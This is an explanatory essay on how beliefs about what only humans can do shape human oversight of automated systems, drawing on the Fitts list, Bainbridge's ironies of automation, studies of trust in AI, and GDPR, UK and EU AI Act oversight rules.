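# Beliefs about what only humans can do, and where they place human oversight of machines

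## Leaving humans the part that needs judgment

Human oversight of machines means that a person approves, checks, corrects or audits what an automated system does. Organizations that automate a job usually leave people the part they think needs "judgment". In American health insurance, for example, many states require a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, to review the patient's file and the coverage policy before the insurer denies a claim on medical grounds. Regulators told the newsroom ProPublica that they expect these doctors to use their expertise in deciding. But former employees of the insurer Cigna said that an algorithm flagged claims in which the test or procedure did not match what the company accepted for the diagnosis, and company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. According to *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, in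 the trade outlet Becker's, ProPublica reported that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that it created the system to speed up approval of claims for certain routine screenings, and it later posted a rebuttal, according to a follow-up article that the doctors' group PNHP republished.

A federal program now has a similar requirement. Since January 2026, Medicare, the public insurer that mainly covers older Americans, has required advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states under a pilot called WISeR. Private companies handle the requests and may use AI, but a human clinician must review every denial (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the program's records. Cohen (2026) writes for the group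 in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records show widespread delays and denials of care. A count of denials doesn't show whether the clinicians' reviews caught any errors.

Both arrangements rest on a boundary claim, a statement that a given task does or does not need a human. This raises the questions of how the line between human and machine work has moved as machines improved, and whether an organization that draws the line in the wrong place ends up with people checking where they add least. A wrong line need not have that effect. For example, even if an algorithm reads a claims database better than any doctor, a doctor who phones the patient's clinic may learn something that no claims database holds.

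### The Fitts list

Function allocation is the engineering term for deciding which parts of a job go to people and which to machines. Engineers in the field date it from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. He and nine co-authors drew up eleven statements about whether humans or machines were better at particular tasks. They judged the machines of the day better in speed and force, routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. They judged humans better in six abilities, the last of which was the "ability to exercise judgment".

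The authors used "judgment" to mean an experienced controller's ability to face an emergency unlike any earlier one and still draw on experiences that resemble it. They also wrote that such people were needed for whatever engineers had failed to reduce to logical, preset procedures, so even in 1951 the word partly meant the work that was left over.

Three later works help show what became of the human column. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) lists several abilities that computers had acquired by then. For *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) put the eleven statements to 249 engineering students and to 2,948 online respondents in 103 countries. Their poll measures people's beliefs about machines rather than what machines can do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues,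 2026) reviews AI capabilities.

| Where humans led in 1951 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Taken over, in the opinion of de Winter and Hancock's respondents |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Taken over for many purposes. By 2011 computers led in face recognition and lip-reading under certain circumstances, according to de Winter and Dodou |
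| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Partly taken over. Margondai and colleagues still credit people with an advantage on novel problems and long tasks, mostly from tests of 2023 to 2025, and add that several gaps narrowed or closed while they were writing |
| Storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant facts | Taken over, again in the opinion of the 2015 respondents |
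| Reasoning inductively | Largely taken over, through machine learning, which draws general rules from data |
| Exercising judgment | Depends on what the word means |

Fitts and his co-authors limited their comparison to "present-day machines" and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". In 1962 Fitts wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list", and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

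Designers kept using the list anyway, and de Winter and Dodou set out to explain why. They see it as a scientific theory rather than a set of instructions for engineers. They score it on six criteria that philosophers and cognitive scientists apply to theories: plausible assumptions, a reasonable explanation, intelligibility, simplicity, fit with observed data, and the ability to predict new cases. Their main argument is that people automate a function if the machine surpasses the human at it, and that automating it otherwise makes no sense. Aviation, robotics and driving all roughly fit this pattern, since machines do the routine work and operators still do the diagnosis and planning. Newer models of function allocation capture more detail, but each tends to fit only a narrow setting.

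Some recent evidence points the same way, at least for physical work. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), a person and a robot shared a task, one controlling position and the other force. Participants preferred the split the list suggests to its reverse, and rated it more useful and satisfying than working without the robot's help.

Still, a theory can accurately predict how designers divide work even if the designers are mistaken about what machines can do in a given year. The defence gives good reason to expect that people will keep the tasks they think machines do badly, but it does not show whether they are right about those tasks.

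The best-known objection comes from the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who deny that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses that a designer can match up. In Dekker's words, quoted by de Winter and Dodou, using a computer's strength "does not replace a human weakness" but creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. A pilot who leans on the autopilot gets worse at flying by hand, and so is less skilled when taking back the controls than the designer assumed. Dekker and Woods advised developers to ask how people and machines can coordinate instead of who does what. More recently, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) wrote in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that swapping one part for another works only when the parts do not interact and do not wear noticeably.

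De Winter and Dodou reply that the 1951 report had already described the pilot's loss of skill, and that theories of coordination do not explicitly settle whether to automate a function. The dispute continues in *Ergonomics and human factors*, where De Winter and Eisma (2025) complain that critics reject the list by reflex and warn that in systems thinking everything is related to everything else and nothing can be tested.

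The objection to human-machine comparisons seems to me to identify a real limit when applied to oversight, and the limit is visible in the list itself. When a machine takes over a task, the person's job often changes from doing the task to watching the machine do it, but the human column doesn't include watching a machine for errors. The report urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down, and it proposed that machines should monitor people.

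*Correction: the opening sentence of the paragraph above came out garbled. It should read: "For oversight, the objection points to a real limit, and one can see it in the list itself."*

### Bainbridge's ironies

The Fitts list assigns people the tasks they do better than machines. Many organizations instead automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. This human residual is the part of a job that people keep because the organization believes machines cannot do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of the consequences in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing on process plants and flight decks. She describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove him, but still leaves him the tasks that "the designer cannot think how to automate". Nobody chose those tasks to suit a person, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection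 of them, often with little support.

After automation, the operator still has to monitor the process and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. After months of monitoring, an operator who once ran the plant smoothly may make it oscillate around its target, as a beginner would. He also lacks a feel for the plant's current state, which manual operators used to build up by arriving a quarter to half an hour before their shift. And he has to take over when the process is behaving strangely and requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have.

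Monitoring is harder than it looks. Vigilance studies going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950 found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

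The last step of Bainbridge's argument bears most directly on oversight. She concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task". The company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it is working. If engineers can fully specify the decisions, a computer can make them faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply more exact criteria, so no person can verify them in real time. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. But if human judgment was too poor for the job, it is also a weak standard for accepting or rejecting the computer's answer.

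The vigilance finding concerns quiet displays and rare events, so it does not explain what happened with Cigna's doctors, who had a constant stream of cases. Pace is a likelier cause there. The article that PNHP republished describes a company dashboard with something like a productivity score, based on how quickly a medical director cleared cases. The operator's task is impossible only when time is short and the operator sees nothing the machine does not. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't hurried. A reviewer who has an afternoon to decide and knows relevant facts missing from the machine's data is in a better position than her control-room operator.

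*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) nonetheless applies the argument to text-generating systems. It describes how users become evaluators of machine output, a demanding role, and recommends deciding in advance who does which tasks. Bainbridge also expected people to keep a role for reasons besides efficiency, including that the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

### Three meanings of judgment

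That last reason has nothing to do with who is more accurate, but the difference is often hard to see because people use "judgment" in several senses. Sometimes it means predicting from experience that a person cannot write down, as the veteran controller does. It can also mean deciding what counts as a good outcome. And people use it when they want somebody to sign a decision, explain it and take the blame for it.

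Margondai and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowing what to want and being able to check what one gets. Checking is mostly a form of prediction. A doctor who reviews a machine's diagnosis is forming a diagnosis of her own, and if the machine predicts better than she does, her check is much less useful. The exception is work that is easier to verify than to produce, such as a citation that anyone can look up.

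Machines have become much better at prediction. In a 2024 experiment that the same review describes, the median score on diagnostic reasoning was 92% for the language model GPT-4 alone, 76% for physicians who could use it, and 74% for physicians who could not. A year later, a system that combined several model calls correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases. Twenty-one physicians averaged 20%, though the researchers had barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues.

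Suppose a machine reads lung scans better than any radiologist and puts the chance that a small spot is cancer at 4%. Someone still has to decide whether 4% justifies a biopsy. If missing a cancer is as bad as 50 needless biopsies, the break-even chance is 1 in 51, or about 2%, and the patient should have the biopsy. If it is only as bad as 10, the break-even chance rises to 1 in 11, or about 9%, and waiting is better. A more accurate machine would improve the 4% estimate without settling whether to use 50 or 10. It could predict which number patients prefer, but whether their preference should decide the matter would still be open. The machine's accuracy also doesn't determine who is accountable to the family if the hospital waits and the spot proves malignant.

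A machine can therefore become better than the radiologist at prediction without changing the other two meanings of judgment. Neither obviously requires a doctor to read the scan again. A hospital can choose its ratio once, with advice from patients, and a named doctor can answer for the whole service. Some will object that answering for a decision is hollow if the doctor has not examined it. The Cigna case supports this objection, because a doctor who signs after 1.2 seconds knows almost nothing about the decision.

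### Forms of oversight duty

An oversight duty requires a named person or role to approve, check, correct or audit a machine's work. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) gives a finer classification, with 20 levels of decision authority between person and machine, and sorts tasks by whether they need an audit of the process, the output, or both. Four broad forms are enough here to show how differently these duties use a person's time.

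The most familiar approach is to have a person approve each case, as WISeR's clinicians must do for denials. The reviewers' work grows with the number of cases, and their review improves results only where they predict better than the machine or have information that isn't in the record.

Under exception handling, the machine settles ordinary cases and a person takes the rest. A rule that divides cases this way is called deferral. Dividing the work saves effort, but something has to recognize the exceptions, and the people who handle them get little practice on ordinary cases. The operators Bainbridge described had this kind of duty.

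Auditing means examining a sample closely. Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials, or 1.2 seconds each. In the same time, they could have spent ten minutes on each of 600 randomly chosen denials, enough to estimate the share of wrong denials to within about four percentage points. The audit would not have helped a patient whose wrongly denied claim fell outside the sample, which is a serious argument for reviewing every case if reviewers really examine each one. Margondai and colleagues suggest that auditors also test the reviewers, by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many they catch.

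Finally, people can set the goals that the machine and its operators pursue. In WISeR, that duty lies with the federal agency that runs Medicare, which decided how to pay the contractors. Hanson reports that their pay depends on requests that did not lead to a paid claim, and that they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. A clinician who reviews denials one at a time has no say over that formula.

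## How people come to believe that a task needs a human

An insurer that has doctors review denials, or a manager who sends unusual cases to staff, has to predict where the machine will go wrong. Test results sometimes show this. When they don't, people judge by how hard the task is for a person, how the machine did on something similar, or whether the work seems to need feeling or experience. Economists and psychologists have studied several of these shortcuts, mostly with members of the public rather than the managers and regulators who create oversight duties.

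### Judging a machine by what people find hard

Someone who can't add two small numbers probably can't do algebra either. Suppose a teacher has equal numbers of strong and weak pupils. Strong pupils get 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and weak pupils get 80% and 20%. If a pupil misses an easy question, the odds are 20 to 1 that the pupil is weak, because weak pupils miss them 20 times as often. If a pupil misses a hard question, the odds are only 2 to 1.

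The teacher's reasoning depends on everyone finding the same questions easy, and ChatGPT did not fit that pattern in 2023. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested version 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average adult who took the test. But it missed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly everybody could do. A mistake by ChatGPT on an easy question was therefore no stronger evidence of low ability than a mistake on a hard one.

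Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that people would treat it as stronger evidence anyway, and they call the habit human projection. In their model, a person's idea of how hard a task is for the machine is a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the machine

If λ is 0, the person correctly judges how hard tasks are for the machine. If λ is 1, the person assumes that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the machine.

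To test this, they asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results on the mathematics questions and 222 others to predict the results of a randomly chosen person. On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success, which was nearly right. But they misjudged how its success varied with difficulty, expecting about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest.

Participants then saw one of ChatGPT's results and revised their prediction for a different, hard question. Mistakes on easy questions lowered confidence more than mistakes on hard ones, but the estimates imply a difference of only about 5 percentage points. Difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT succeeded, as solving a question that most people miss raised confidence by about 13 points more than solving an easy one. Projection can therefore make people trust a machine too much, after an impressive success, as well as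 too little.

Dreyfuss and Raux also consider how an employer who projects completely (λ = 1) would assign an easy task and a hard task. If the machine beats people at the hard task, the employer concludes that it is more capable in general and gives it the easy task too. If it does worse than people, the employer gives both tasks to people. Dividing the work is therefore never stable, even when it would be best. Keeping people on both tasks is always stable, because an employer who never uses the machine never sees evidence against a low opinion of it. Any organization that reserves a task for people and never tries the machine on it faces the same problem.

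In the experiment that followed, participants assigned 60 questions, one at a time, to either a random person or an AI, and saw whether each answer was right. People answered 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones correctly. The AI got 66% of both right, so the best policy was to assign easy questions to people and hard ones to the AI. Some participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others saw it presented as a "black box". Everyone then made a final choice between a person and the AI for each type of question. Among 117 participants, 34% of the Morgan group chose the AI for both types, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best policy was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group.

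The result on better choices is less secure than those figures suggest. Raux (2024) registered the trial as *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, planning for 300 to 320 participants and predicting that the black-box group would choose the best split more often. Among the 309 people first recruited, the black-box group handed over everything less often but did not choose the best split more often. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that participants had misjudged which questions people find hard. They then recruited the 117 and told them which questions were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level.

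The experiment also tested only one mistake, giving the machine too much. The opposite mistake, keeping everything for people, would matter most for a human residual, but Raux left it to a possible follow-up in the registration.

A field test with parents used Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData that matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked. When Dewey errs, it gives a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Both answers are useless to that parent, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

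Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful conversations with a chatbot, Dewey, and then two failures. Half the parents saw failures that a person might have made, and half saw stranger ones that other parents had rated as equally useless. Trust fell 75% more after the stranger failures. When offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 39% of the parents who had seen the stranger failures chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it. Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, so the parents who turned away from it gave up a good service.

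Dreyfuss and Raux do not call this irrational. Someone who knows almost nothing about how a machine works needs a starting point, and human performance is the pattern they know best. Relying on that pattern becomes a problem when they continue to do so after the machine's own record is available.

### From one answer to the next

People also use what they have seen a model get right or wrong to judge whether it will answer other questions correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this mapping from observations to beliefs the human generalization function.

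They measured it with an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers searched for pairs that did, and collected 18,972 examples. They then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their minds. It did fairly well, which means people generalize in consistent ways. It also predicted more changes of mind after a wrong answer than after a right one.

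People can judge consistently and still be wrong. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models. The weaker one can do only arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user soon learns the weaker model's limits and uses it only for arithmetic. After seeing the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, the user trusts it with all mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the stronger model gets a third of its work wrong and the weaker one none, even though the stronger model can answer everything the weaker one can.

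To see whether real models behave like this, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them against the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. If the model answers correctly, the score rises with the person's confidence, b. If it answers wrongly, the score rises with the person's doubt, multiplied by a weight α:

score = b for a right answer, α × (1 − b) for a wrong one

A larger α represents more serious mistakes. At α = 1, the score suits a user who relies on the model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong. At α = 99, it suits a user who wants to be 99% sure the model is right before relying on it.

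With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold, at 0.569, and the small model Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. At the 99% threshold their positions reversed, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 at 0.379. GPT-4 was still far more capable, but its good answers led people to expect success on other questions that it then got wrong, and such mistakes dominate the score at that threshold. Llama-2, another model in the comparison, correctly worked out an economic quantity and then failed a simple sum. A manager who stopped checking its sums because its economics looked right would be removing human review where it was still needed.

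The reversal is a weak result, though. A gap of 0.013 is small for an estimate based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and BERT stood in for the people who would decide where to use a model. All eight models are also long out of date. These objections don't affect the calculus example, which shows only that a better model can do worse work if people misread its strengths. How often that happens with today's models is unknown.

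### Tasks that seem subjective, patients who feel unique

Both kinds of inference start from something the machine did, but people also form views about tasks they have never seen a machine attempt. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) asked whether trust depends on how objective a task seems, meaning how far it involves facts one can count or measure rather than opinion or intuition. Participants thought algorithms were better than human experts at analysing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners.

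Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) includes an experiment with Facebook ads. About 2.1% of people who saw an ad for dating advice from a human clicked on it, against 0.5% for advice from an algorithm. For financial advice the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, which was treated as no difference. Another ad for the dating algorithm drew more clicks when it said that objective data were the best way to choose a partner.

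Clicks are a rough measure of belief, because somebody might think an algorithm is perfectly good at matchmaking and still want to talk to a person about it. And of the more than 57,000 participants in Castelo and colleagues' six experiments, all but about 1,400 came from the two online field studies.

The more telling experiment kept the task the same and varied what participants read about it. Participants predicted the value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the numerical description and 0.22 with the emotional one. When participants had first read that algorithms can compose music and recognize emotions, the gap nearly disappeared (0.40 and 0.36). So whether the forecast seemed to need a human depended partly on what participants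 read beforehand. Castelo and colleagues add that proof that an algorithm performs better may not persuade people who see the task as subjective.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that people were less likely to use health care from an automated provider, would pay less for it, and gave less weight to how well the provider performed. They attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", a concern that AI is less able than a human to account for a patient's "unique characteristics and circumstances" (quoted in NYU's *Patients Trust Doctors Over Medical AI*, 2019, which counts nine studies in the project).

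Patients who feel their case is unique can be right to expect a doctor to do better than a machine if the doctor can see facts that are missing from the machine's data, such as a change of job that nobody entered in the file. But when the facts are in the file, feeling unique is no reason to expect this.

Critics who reanalysed the data in 2020 found that people preferred humans only when the human and the machine had equal records. When participants knew that the AI performed better, they clearly preferred the AI. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. They see resistance as one consideration that people weigh along with cost and performance. On either account, good enough evidence of performance can outweigh the preference for a doctor, at least for patients who see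 the evidence.

### Redefining what is human

People can change their idea of what being human involves when a machine masters something they thought of as human. Some changed their idea of intelligence after computers won at chess. When the program AlphaGo was beating the best players of the board game Go, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed a similar defensiveness in conversations, which tended to drift to what AI could not yet do.

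They tested the idea in five studies with 5,111 people. They first listed 20 human attributes. Ten were "shared" with AI, including using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten were "distinctive", such as having a sense of humor, being moral and having relationships. A survey of 200 people confirmed that respondents saw a much larger gap between humans and AI on the distinctive ones.

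In Santoro and Monin's main test, described in Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Readers of the AI article rated distinctively human attributes as more essential than readers of the tree article did. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to give lower ratings to attributes that humans share with AI, but they did not. Further studies checked whether the effect came from thinking of AI as a person, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. In one, mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce the effect.

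Participants rated how important traits were to human nature. Nobody asked them who should approve a loan or read a scan, and someone can think humor essential to being human without thinking an auditor needs it. In an article for the psychologists' society SPSP, Santoro and Monin raise the consequences for work only as questions. They also note that participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became well known, and wonder whether regular users still feel threatened.

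The list is still relevant to oversight because it puts "forecasting the future" among the shared attributes and "being moral" among the distinctive ones. If people carry this division into the workplace, they will defend human judgment more as a way of deciding what is right than as a way of predicting. As with the lung scans, that defense does not by itself require a person to check each case.

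### Knowledge nobody can write down

In addition to the mental shortcuts described so far, there is an explicit argument from economists about what machines cannot do. It builds on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. Most cyclists, for instance, cannot explain how they keep their balance. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used this idea to explain which jobs computers had changed. A programmer has to spell out every step of a task, so computers took over tasks whose steps people could state, such as bookkeeping, and people kept the rest. Autor later called this obstacle Polanyi's paradox.

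In a 2004 book, Levy and Murnane used the example of a driver turning left across oncoming traffic, who has to judge speeds, gaps and other drivers' intentions. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce this. By 2010 Google was testing automated cars on public roads, and its sister company Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. The cars keep to areas the company has approved. People still have a part in the driving, but mostly by giving remote guidance when the software can't confidently handle a situation, rather than by steering.

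Levy and Murnane may have been right that nobody could write down the rules, but their conclusion failed because engineers no longer needed written rules. A machine that learns from examples can pick up a skill that no driver can put into words. Their argument held up well for the programs of its day, and their account of routine clerical work was largely correct, but their forecast depended on programmers continuing to write out the steps. People's inability to explain how they do a task was once a decent reason to keep it for people, but it is now a poor one.

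In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed this difference, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Natural selection has had millions of years to refine seeing and walking, so they feel effortless even though they are very complicated. Abstract reasoning is more recent, and it may be less difficult than it feels.

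Moravec's paradox is a good warning against judging how hard a task is for machines by how hard it feels to people, and it described the robots of the 1980s well. It has been less reliable about which tasks would stay difficult. Recognizing faces is an ancient skill of just the kind Moravec had in mind, yet computers had already begun to overtake people at it by 2011. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox mainly describes which problems AI researchers found worth working on, and does little to predict which will turn out easy or hard.

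Human projection leads people to expect machines to fail at what people find hard, whereas Moravec's paradox implies that machines will fail at what people find easy. ChatGPT 3.5 followed neither pattern on the school mathematics questions, since how hard a question was for humans was almost no help in predicting whether it would fail.

### When people expect too much

People often overrate machines, so a misplaced boundary can leave too little work with humans as well as too much. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer trivia questions in sets of 12 and estimate both their own score and a partner's. Workers who got no feedback expected a human partner to beat them by 0.8 points and an AI partner to beat them by 3.0. Workers who saw the true scores after every set still estimated, after 16 sets, that accurate AI partners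 scored about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate human partners.

You, Yang and Li (2022) found a similar tendency in the five experiments of *Algorithmic versus Human Advice*. People generally followed advice from an algorithm more than identical advice from a human. This need not contradict Castelo's results, because trivia has right answers and choosing a partner doesn't obviously have one. Together, the studies suggest that people expect too much of machines on factual questions and too little on personal ones. An organization whose managers shared this tendency would have reviewers check hiring decisions but not factual summaries, regardless of where the errors were.

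In an experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), participants made choices that depend on taste, such as how much risk to accept, how long to wait for a larger payment and how much to share with someone else. They also predicted what GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would choose on behalf of a user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that it would choose as they had. Those with more experience of AI did not predict noticeably better.

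Participants assumed that the machine broadly shared their preferences, even though the questions called for judgment about what counts as a good outcome, where one might expect people to guard their role closely. He and colleagues show with a mathematical model that people who make this assumption can delegate too much, and that a better-aligned AI can leave them worse off because they then delegate more. They did not observe anyone doing so in the experiment.

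Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, argue that overrating a machine is more dangerous than underrating it. In their model, a worker with limited time decides how much effort to put into each project alongside an AI. A worker who underrates the AI puts in more effort than necessary, so the gains from a better AI arrive slowly. A worker who overrates it puts in too little, and over some range a more capable AI makes the joint result worse. The paper contains no new data, but it cites a 2025 trial by the research group METR, in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, and still believed afterwards that they had saved time. The trial measured the tools of early 2025, and the finding most likely to hold for later tools is that the programmers misjudged their own speed.

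### From a belief to an assignment

Few of these researchers traced a belief to its effect on someone's job, and the nearest case comes from investment. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, by Basu, Dennis and colleagues, reports two randomized experiments, a field study and interviews with people who assess investments. The experts thought AI could use explicit knowledge (facts and criteria that someone can state) well, but doubted that it could use tacit knowledge, the kind Polanyi described.

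That doubt changed how the experts treated the AI's advice. When the AI advised against an investment, they moved their evaluations towards its advice, because they thought a stated criterion could be enough to rule an investment out. When it recommended investing, its advice had no significant effect. The recommendation prompted the experts to examine the investment themselves, looking for the tacit qualities they thought the AI had missed, and they often reached a different conclusion. They did not treat human advice this way.

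Here a boundary claim did affect where people spent their effort. The experts checked recommendations to invest more closely than rejections. Whether that was a mistake depends on where the AI's errors were. If it wrongly rejected many good companies, the experts should have checked the rejections more closely. They would rarely have discovered those errors, because they couldn't see the returns on investments that were never made.

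Patients' beliefs can also give clinics a commercial reason to have doctors oversee AI. According to NYU Stern, resistance to medical AI disappeared in studies by Longoni and colleagues when a physician added input to the automated service. Bonezzi therefore recommends enlisting physicians to "verify and endorse" the AI's recommendations. A clinic that took this advice would be giving its doctors an oversight duty in order to reassure patients. The doctors might also catch errors, but the duty could reassure patients without catching any.

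Beyond these two cases, the link is mostly conjecture. A hospital's decision about who signs a report also depends on insurers, unions, regulators and cost, and a manager may keep the doctor even while thinking the machine is better. Even the investment experts were only deciding for themselves how closely to look at a proposal. An assignment binds other people, and it can stay in force after the person who wrote it has changed their mind.

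## How the belief becomes a duty, and why the duty stays

A manager who chooses to check a machine's work can stop at any time, but if a legislature, a defense ministry or a licensing board has written the check into a rule, somebody has to propose a change and defend it. Some of these rules only forbid leaving a decision entirely to a machine, while others list what the human must be able to do.

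### The right not to be judged by a machine alone

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, has given people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal consequences for them or affects them about as seriously. An organization may still leave such a decision to a machine if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly agrees. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person state their case, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

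The idea is older than modern AI, and an earlier version appeared in a 1995 directive. Explaining its draft in 1992, the European Commission warned that an official may give a computer's result too much weight because it looks objective, and stop taking responsibility. The drafters were worried about people deferring to machines as well as about bad machines. Having a person oversee the machine is an odd remedy for deference, because that person may defer too.

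The word "solely" also leaves a loophole. If a clerk clicks "approve" on every result, the organization can argue that a human took part, so the right does not apply. European data protection authorities have said that token involvement does not count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's highest court narrowed the loophole further in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

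Britain put a similar test into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not set a minimum review time or list steps a reviewer must take, though ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

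Under the same Act, organizations may now leave most important decisions to a machine if they tell the person about the decision and provide human intervention on request. The limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health records. British law therefore requires more of a human whom an organization claims to have involved, but also lets the organization move staff from approving every case to hearing complaints.

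### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act describes the overseer's abilities in more detail. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. They must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output in any particular case, and to halt the system safely.

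These duties fall mostly on the company that supplies the system. Another article requires the organization using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not set a number of errors that an overseer must catch. A supplier could provide a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and the overseer might still miss most of the errors.

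Article 14 directs overseers in particular to risks that remain after the supplier has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The overseer, much like Bainbridge's plant operator, handles what is left. Engineers would probably have tested already for any risk they could describe precisely, so many of the remaining errors will be ones nobody foresaw. A caseworker who knows the family might still notice such an error.

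For remote biometric systems, such as one that picks a face out of a crowd, the Act goes further and requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if it would be disproportionate.

How much the second person helps depends on whether the two check separately. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of false matches get past both. But if the second checker sees the first one's answer and goes along with it, the figure stays at 20%. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will tend to make the same mistakes even when they don't talk, so the true figure is probably between 4% and 20%.

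Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, which would give companies a recognized way to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

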